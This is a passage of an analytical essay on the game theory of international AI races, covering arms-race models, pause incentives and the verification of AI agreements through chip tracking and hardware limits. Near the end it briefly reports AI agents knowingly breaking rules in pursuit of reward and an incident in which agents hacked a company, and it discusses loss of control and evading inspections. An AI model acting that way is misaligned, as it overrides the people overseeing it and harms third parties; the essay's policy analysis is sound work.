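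Like a follower of Schmitt, a defender of Girard can attribute Franco-German reconciliation to a common fear of the Soviet Union, but the reconciliation has outlasted the Soviet Union by more than three decades. France and West Germany also grew less hostile as they became more alike, as neighbouring democracies with similar economies, so likeness evidently doesn't have to lead to conflict.

Both examples are limited guides to AI because the peace in 1815 and in 1945 followed the complete defeat of one side. France and Germany stopped racing only after repeated wars, and an AI race that ended in disaster might leave nobody to reconcile.

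### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, turned reciprocal escalation into mathematics. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two countries. When the two are alike, his model is

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms grow. The rate *k* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The grievance *g* makes it arm even if its rival has no arms.

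Suppose *k* is 0.8, *a* is 1 and *g* is 10. When both countries have 50 units of arms, fear adds 40 and grievance adds 10, while cost subtracts 50. Nothing changes, so the race settles there. In general it settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*), provided that *k* is smaller than *a*. If *k* is 1.1, fear always outweighs cost and arms grow without limit. Starting from no arms, the two races look like this:

| Time | Each side's arms, *k* = 0.8 | Each side's arms, *k* = 1.1 |
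|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 65 |
| 10 | 43 | 172 |
| 20 | 49 | 639 |

An observer could easily confuse the two cases early on, because arms rise in both. Soldiers and factories are limited, so no real race grows forever. The runaway case means only that something outside the equations has to stop the growth.

One calm country can be enough to steady a race. If A reacts at 1.1 but B at only 0.8, the race settles with A at 175 and B at 150, because the product of the two reaction rates, 0.88, is less than the product of the two cost rates, 1. But B ends up with fewer arms than A, and a government that fears its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage may refuse to accept that.

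Goodwill can help even when both countries react strongly. With *k* at 1.1 and *g* at −10, arms fall if both countries start below 100 and grow without limit if both start above it. The two countries could therefore disarm or race depending on how heavily armed they already were when relations improved.

Richardson said these equations show only what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations do not include policy in Clausewitz's sense, because the governments they model cannot foresee where the race is heading or bargain with each other.

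### Where enmity comes from

Game models of AI races usually take enmity as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set its level before their race starts, and Catalini and colleagues also use a fixed rivalry coefficient. Girard claims that the contest itself produces enmity.

Richardson's equations show how much this could matter. If each unit of a rival's arms also adds 0.3 to a country's grievance in the stable race, where *k* is 0.8, the effect is the same as raising *k* to 1.1. The race then grows without limit instead of settling at 50. Someone who measured only each side's fear of the other's arms would wrongly conclude that the race was stable.

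Something similar can happen in the payoff table introduced earlier. Suppose *w* starts at 0 and each round of mutual racing raises it by 0.05. The game starts as a stag hunt, is a Prisoner's Dilemma after six rounds, when *w* is 0.3, and is zero-sum after twenty, when *w* is 1. By then, a treaty that would have been worth 2 points to each side at the start is worth nothing to either.

This is a reason to seek an early agreement, even a modest one. If repeated racing raises *w*, repeated mutual restraint may lower it, as Clausewitz's remarks on weakness and the history of France and Germany both suggest. A short pause could then help by lowering *w* as well as by allowing time for safety work. Girard drew no such practical conclusion, because he expected reciprocity only to escalate conflict.

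Girard's own predictions give some reason to doubt him on that. In an interview with Farge, he said that countries now wanted nuclear weapons in order to use them, and called this mimetic rivalry on a planetary scale. No state has used one in war since 1945. Church Life Journal's *Nuclear Peace as the Mock Version of the Gospel* asks when nuclear war will come rather than why it has not. That is a fair warning against complacency, but it also means that no length of peace would count against the theory. Girard applied the same idea of escalation to Napoleon, pan-German nationalism and Islamist terrorism, and a theory that covers so much is little help in predicting which rivalries will get out of control.

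Girard died in 2015, so applying his theory to the AI races means extending what he wrote about armies and weapons. Some features fit the theory. Chinese developers follow American ones closely, some founders started AI companies in reaction to a rival, and, on Qian's evidence, Washington wants as large a lead as it can get. But following a successful competitor is normal in business, and Mearsheimer can explain Washington's wish by fear alone.

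The two explanations imply different outcomes if one side lost interest. If the United States wants advanced AI largely because China does, it should want it less once China stops trying. Something like this happened after the United States won the race to the Moon and, within four years, stopped sending people there. But companies can sell advanced AI, unlike a Moon landing. Even if every government stopped caring who was ahead, businesses would still want software that does useful work, and developers would still have a reason to compete to supply it.

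## Whether winning an AI race would be worth it

Even bitter rivals have a reason to stop racing if winning would be bad for the winner. Whether that is true of AI depends on how much the winner would gain, how much the loser would suffer, and how likely a hurried project is to end in disaster for both. Several models include these quantities but reach different conclusions, largely because they assume different values.

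### A race between careless teams

Many later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They assume that the first true AI will be extremely powerful, and that several teams are trying to build it. The race works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
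3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

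The range *m* determines how much ability matters compared with carelessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. Differences in ability can matter five times as much as that if *m* is 5, while a careless team can beat a much more able one if *m* is 0.5.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*m*. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

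*s* = *m*/(*en*)

If *m* is at least *n* times *e*, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team takes full precautions. With five teams, *m* must therefore be at least 5 if enmity is 1, but need only be 1 if enmity is 0.2. At *m* = 1, lowering the five teams' enmity from 1 to 0.2 reduces the chance of disaster from 80 per cent to zero. Merging them into two teams while enmity stays at 1 would reduce it only to 50 per cent.

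This model's results depend mostly on enmity, *e*, which is the ratio of what a team loses if a rival succeeds to what it loses in a disaster. Enmity therefore falls when disaster looks worse, even if the team dislikes its rivals as much as ever. A team that expected to lose ten times as much from a disaster as from a rival's success would have an *e* of 0.1.

The model also assumes that full precautions remove all danger and that somebody always builds the AI. It can therefore explain when racers would be careful, but not when they would stop racing.

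### How knowledge of rivals can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for five teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *m* = 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| *e* = 0.2, *m* = 5 | 0% | 0.1% | 9% |
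| *e* = 0.2, *m* = 1 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak, which is unlikely when *m* is large.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its safety below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader has to lower its safety until overtaking is no better than losing, at *s* = Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, however capable the teams are.

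This complicates Kreps's suggestion that a more open race might be safer. Openness could prevent a war caused by miscalculation, but it could also let two rivals see that they are almost level. But secrecy can make it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

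### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. Katzke and Futerman criticise this idea, accepting its supporters' assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage but arguing that this advantage would make the race dangerous even for the side that is ahead.

One danger is that a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent would attack the leader's data centres to prevent this. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence would do, but then it would not be racing either. The leader could try to keep its progress secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide, and spies who learned about it might also steal enough research for the rival to keep up. The rival might also hold off because it thought it could win, but in that case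 the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

The leader could also lose control of what it builds. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, because other states would have time to catch up if AI improved gradually. Such a leap would leave little time to work out how to control the new system, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be especially dangerous.

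The last danger is that a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own as a result of winning. The few people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low payoff because of these dangers. But they describe a case in which a state is too unsure of its rival to hold back. In this case, the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad. Building then carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for holding back, so the United States builds.

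That result depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. If losing control were instead three times as bad as Chinese domination, and China would also lose control one time in ten, the expected harm would be 0.30 from building and 0.24 from holding back, so holding back would be better. The example also leaves out the danger of war, which would count further against building.

The wider argument relies most on the assumption that governments understand superintelligence and put their survival first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that policymakers who have seen no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Such governments would be less likely to start a preventive war, but also less careful about losing control of AI. The danger to democracy may not deter decision-makers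 either, since they might gain the power themselves.

### Profits along the way

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to a race for superintelligence. They accept that the United States could seek a general lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence. A company that wants customers, or a government that wants growth, can have good reasons to hurry even if it does not expect a decisive advantage.

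Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include such rewards in their model. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. Each country can develop AGI at a normal speed or accelerate. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c*. Accelerating against a country that goes at normal speed pays if

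(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so accelerating gains a country 2 points on average. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the harm is less than 2 and a stag hunt if it is more than 2.

If the harm is 3, a country loses 1 point overall by accelerating alone. But AGI may take several rounds to arrive, and faster development may earn extra profit from ordinary products in the meantime. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in each round, an average of nine rounds will pass before it does. An extra profit of more than a ninth of a point per round then outweighs the loss, and a country that commits to one speed for the whole race will accelerate. Commercial profit can therefore keep countries racing even when AGI itself is not worth the danger.

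### A pause out of self-interest

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a loss of control is worth −*C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while one that paused to make its system safe has no chance of losing control.

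Take two equally capable states with *W* = 1, the harshest competition the model allows. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. In one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. The payoffs to each state then depend on how bad a loss of control would be:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
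|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At a cost of 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 5, it is a stag hunt, and a state does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is more than about 20 per cent likely to pause. At 10, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt at a cost of about 1.6, and pausing becomes the better choice even against a racing rival at about 8.9.

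A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. At *W* = 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall when luck has more influence on who wins, because a state then gains less by hurrying.

The two states' interests differ when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 by racing while the leader pauses. At any cost between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. The model thus predicts that the leader will slow down first. An American government that believes it is well ahead and still refuses to pause must think a loss of control unlikely or not very costly, or want something the model leaves out.

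The most important assumption is that the two states lose nothing by pausing together. They stop until superintelligence is perfectly safe, and then one of them wins it as if there had been no delay. If the delay reduced the value of a joint pause to each state from 0.5 to 0.3, the cost at which it makes sense for a state to pause when its rival does would double to about 3.2.

The models also differ on whether a state makes the world safer by holding back alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a careful state may still win. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, so no harm is large enough to justify restraint against a rival that accelerates. If Chinese developers depend on following American ones, as ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap implies, an American pause would slow China somewhat too, and the real situation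 would be closer to Roussel and colleagues' model.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because more people see loss of control as a serious danger. They point to a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, to President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and to a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that year. But governments can also change their minds in the other direction. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that Trump revoked Biden's order as one of his first acts as president, and that his administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race".

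### Racing by mistake

All these models assume that the racers know their own interests. Grace (2026) questions this in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She compares AI developers to chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make the event a chess tournament. In the same way, people can race hard when going fast is not in their own interest.

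Grace's main image is of several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so other cities' hurry is a poor reason to join in. She thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to stop.

A reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that a rival's AI would not destroy only the rival. If the AI obeys its makers, they win and you lose, and if it obeys nobody, everyone loses. The objection is sound, but it shows only that a rival's racing is bad for you. Joining the race helps if it gives a safer project a better chance of finishing first. The objection does not justify racing against a rival that would otherwise have held back.

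Talk of an AI race may help explain why people would race against their own interest. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could encourage haste and conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) compares the rhetoric of the AI race with the reality. In the stag hunt described at the start, restraint is the best choice only for a player who is at least two-thirds confident that the rival will also show restraint. If repeated claims that China is racing lower an American official's confidence from 70 per cent to 60, the official's best choice changes from restraint to racing, even though China has done nothing new.

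Some of the people who spread the story of an AI race also gain from it, though that doesn't make the story false. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as part of a long campaign by AI companies.

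The evidence on whether China is racing to superintelligence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not yet appear determined to do so. Yet Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. Americans who are already worried are unlikely to be reassured that this is a company's plan rather than national policy. If they respond by racing, they may give China's government a reason to make superintelligence its goal.

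### The case for racing

A defender of racing can accept that a race is dangerous and still think holding back is worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that a country a few months behind on AGI could stay behind permanently. He expects any agreement to be unstable, because each side could break out too easily and would fear that the other was about to.

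Hunter Ash, quoted in the same essay, adds that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI would itself bring its advantages, and a country that had held back could not retaliate afterwards. Ash concludes that deterrence can't keep anyone from racing unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

The Lowy Institute opposes the race but expects states to run it. It thinks they regard certain defeat and the loss of their sovereignty as worse than a likely catastrophe. But when physicists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. The physicists went ahead only after calculations showed the risk was tiny.

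A rival that can't be persuaded to stop is a stronger reason to race. Even in a stag hunt, a government that is sure China will continue regardless has no reason to stop alone. But it has no reason to be more careless than it must be. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its lead is at least as large as its enmity takes full precautions. A determined rival can therefore justify staying ahead, and even widening the lead, without justifying a rush to release unsafe systems.

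The leader also has to be able to use its advantage. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of racing to explain what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If the leader lets its rival catch up, it has won little, but if it uses the time to disable the rival, the rival has a reason to attack first. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Amodei's answer combines military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI. Such an offer would reduce the winner's advantage and make a pause easier for both sides, provided the rival believed it.

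### One race, two estimates of risk

Two governments can agree on what victory, defeat and disaster are worth and still be in different games, because they disagree about how likely disaster is. The writer of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, who teaches philosophy, shows this with a simple model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount, unless the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both suffer a doom worth −*D*. Racing against a rival that holds back is a mistake if the chance of doom is greater than

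*W*/(*W* + *D*)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 per cent, which is close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. How much a side would lose to a victorious rival does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how confident each side must be that the other will hold back.

The table gives the payoffs when winning is worth 1 and doom costs 9:

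| | If the chance of doom is 5% | If the chance of doom is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0 | 0 |
| **It races alone** | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| **Both race** | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| **It holds back alone** | −1.40 | −2.60 |

A government that puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one that puts it at 20 per cent is in a stag hunt. If they face each other, the optimist races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist knows this and races too, although it thinks racing alone would be a terrible idea.

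Both would still be better off with a pause, even by the optimist's estimate. The pessimist needs only reassurance, but the optimist would keep the agreement only if the likely loss from cheating exceeded the half-point gain.

The optimist may not want a pause if it is also confident of winning. With a 5 per cent chance of doom and an 80 per cent chance of beating its rival, it expects 0.12 from a race, which is more than the 0 it gets from a pause. Its rival, using the same estimates, expects −1.02. The optimist would therefore reject an even-handed pause, but the two could still strike a bargain. The rival would gain by offering the leader concessions worth more than 0.12, perhaps by accepting limits that preserved the leader's advantage. This brings back the commitment problem, because the leader would have to believe that the concessions would last.

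Experts' estimates fall on both sides of the 10 per cent threshold. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. Leaders may also value victory more than the essay assumes. One of its readers pointed out that someone who expects fast progress in AI to save them from dying of old age has much to gain from speed.

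New evidence could bring these estimates closer together. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such evidence may persuade an optimistic government that it is in a stag hunt. But convincing evidence that the risk was only 5 per cent would give a government that had been ready to hold back a reason to cheat.

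## Whether an agreement on AI could be checked in time

A government that would gain by racing while its rival held back has a reason to keep an agreement only if the rival would discover a violation in time to respond. Governments could in principle station inspectors in every data centre. But states have seldom accepted close inspection even of ordinary weapons, and fear of cheating only partly explains why.

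### Too little to reassure, too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a state complying with an agreement can prove it by letting inspectors in. If inspections had no other effect, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base they are visiting. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack.

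An invented example shows how inspections strict enough to deter cheating can make an attack more attractive than the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 2 to each side, an arms race 1 and successful cheating 3. If inspections catch a cheat with probability *q*, and getting caught leads to an arms race, cheating is worth 3 − 2*q* on average, so *q* must be at least one-half to deter it. Suppose also that an attack is worth 1 without inspections, and that what the inspectors learn raises its value by 1.5*q*. The agreement is then worth more than an attack as long as *q* is below two-thirds, so any value between one-half and two-thirds works for both sides. If the inspectors' knowledge adds 3*q* instead, *q* must be below one-third to prevent an attack but at least one-half to prevent cheating, so no level of inspection works.

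Opening up to inspection therefore creates another commitment problem, because the inspecting side can't credibly promise not to use what it learns. In Iraq, the office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, so inspections thorough enough to clear him would have helped his enemies.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the banned item is small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or kept near other secrets. A ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. States can avoid the trade-off if spies and satellites reveal enough without inspections.

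### What inspectors could see of an AI project

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors checking an AI agreement have to track new chips, find existing chips that nobody has declared, and make sure that the chips they know about do only permitted work.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort.

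Hidden chips are harder to check for. The research organisation Epoch AI, looking only for large sites, has located data centres that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellite images reliably show data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. If dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, finding hidden ones will be the first of the three tasks to become impossible. But if inspectors could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

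Algorithms leave no such physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that checks on known chips cannot prevent researchers from developing and using better algorithms in a secret data centre. The checks could still keep those algorithms off monitored chips, which would probably include those in all the largest data centres. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even easier to hide. Aarne and Petrie warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a thief might have to compromise only one protected device to take a powerful model out of the system.

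Counting the chips in a large commercial data centre should be fairly safe by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. Finding out what the chips are used for is riskier, because the same building may hold unreleased models, customers' data and military work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to reduce that exposure. The inspecting side records a hash of all data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that identifies data without revealing their contents. If challenged later, the operator must show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. This could expose undeclared work, but someone would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

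Even a suspicion that the other side has fooled the monitors could ruin an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers two fallbacks. States could let each other see everything their chips do, or they could switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Inspecting an idle chip reveals few secrets, so switching off largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, but it gives up everything the chip would have earned.

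### Why the time to respond shrinks

Inspections help only if a government has time to act on what they find. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how that time changes during a pause. In this scenario, two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so after a year each country's research could run twice as fast as at the start.

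The follower begins six months behind the leader, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped advancing. The gap stays the same during the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close the gap by cheating, because it has more chips to use.

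In Gan's model, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both show restraint, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. If inspectors detect cheating in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or just under the 2.5 from restraint. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

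A shorter response time requires more intensive inspections. If inspections find a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. To deter cheating, *m* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by not racing. So *m* can be at most about 0.056, and the agreement fails if *w* is below 6.89 months.

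| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Since a race is worth 1, both countries would rather race than pay for adequate inspections after month 18.9. That is far short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tests other assumptions:

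| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both also commit to equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
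| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

These dates come from payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so the calculation shows only when restraint is possible.

Gan counts the follower's cheating as a success once the follower overtakes the paused leader, which may make an agreement look harder than it is. In his example, even a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

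Other assumptions make an agreement look easier. Gan counts the resources inspections use but leaves out the danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman think is the main obstacle. He also assumes lower risks in the game than in his simulation of AI development, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no inspections can deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to be believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. A shared danger can therefore give both sides a reason to sign and also make violations harder to punish.

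The response time shrinks in Gan's analysis because the analysis takes the growth of computing power as given. An agreement that also capped the number of chips would slow this decline, and a complete freeze would stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten's account of chip production suggests that governments could enforce such a cap, though the cap would hurt businesses that use AI for ordinary work.

### Limits built into the chips

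Aarne and Petrie propose building the checks into the hardware. A second processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would prove chosen facts about the chip's work without revealing everything else. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee and think it could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

An agreement could use such chips only to check whether each state was keeping the rules. Or the chips could enforce the rules, for example by blocking the training of any model above a certain size unless it had passed safety checks. They would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large share of them, had signed the change cryptographically.

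A state that breaks an agreement probably gets a smaller head start if the agreement relies on verification alone than if limits are built into the chips. Under verification alone, a rival that discovers the violation can immediately drop the restrictions on its own chips. If the limits were built in, a state that had secretly found a way around them could race ahead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable.

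But such agreements could also collapse suddenly, because every state would have many chips ready for forbidden work. Limits built into the chips would prevent a quick exit, because a state that wanted to leave openly would have to start making unrestricted chips again, which would give the others some warning. That protection could matter more than the head start if a violator needed only hours to win a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie don't find this plausible at present.

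The worst failure of limits built into chips would come from a software flaw. A state that found one might remove the limits from huge numbers of its own chips at once, then refuse to sign any update that would remove them from everyone else's. The rules would also be hard to write, because a chip can measure the size of a calculation but often can't detect what someone will do with the result.

Aarne and Petrie estimate how large a head start an agreement could survive. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. Let *d* be the chance that a race ends in disaster, and *h* the chance that the first side to defect would win. Defeat and disaster are both worth 0, so cheating doesn't pay if

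*V* × (1 − *d*) × *h* < 1

If *V* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as *h* is below 74 per cent. If *V* is 2, the limit drops to 56 per cent, which leaves little room for a head start. Treating defeat as no better than disaster also makes the agreement look more stable than it is. If defeat were worth 0.3, the first limit would drop from 74 to 68 per cent.

### What exists in 2026

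Tools for locating chips are the closest to ready. Nvidia introduced one called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, or about 0.5 per cent of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's count.

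The Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track their advanced processors, was still a bill at the start of December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The industry's trade association had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

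One way to track a chip is to time its replies to trusted servers. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, and inspector visits as established but invasive. The bill would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to check for a valid licence before they connect.

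The United States is developing these tools to enforce its own export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests they could serve as a trial for later agreements, but China has little reason to trust a tracking system that an American company runs for American officials. Tracking a chip's location also can't show what the chip is computing.

The more ambitious schemes, including the fingerprinting method, are still proposals. Hardware-enabled guarantees would require a chip design that rival states trusted, an international body to oversee production, and a register of chips and data centres. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security features are a useful start but probably too weak for agreements with such high stakes.

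### What checking could do about enmity

If the races are a failure of trust, as some think, working verification would supply much of the missing trust. It would also ease the commitment problem, because a state could respond to a broken promise before suffering too much harm.

Detecting violations does not deter them, though, unless a response follows. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government tends to overlook violations to protect an agreement. It also doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. Better evidence might help with the first problem, which is one of enforcement, but even perfect inspections would not remove the second.

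Aarne and Petrie's formula can show how much enmity there could be between two sides before verification stopped working. Suppose each side again subtracts *w* times its rival's result from its own, and that *V* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent. Two equal sides would each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if neither got a head start.

| *w* | The agreement holds if the first to defect has a chance of winning below |
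|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 50% |

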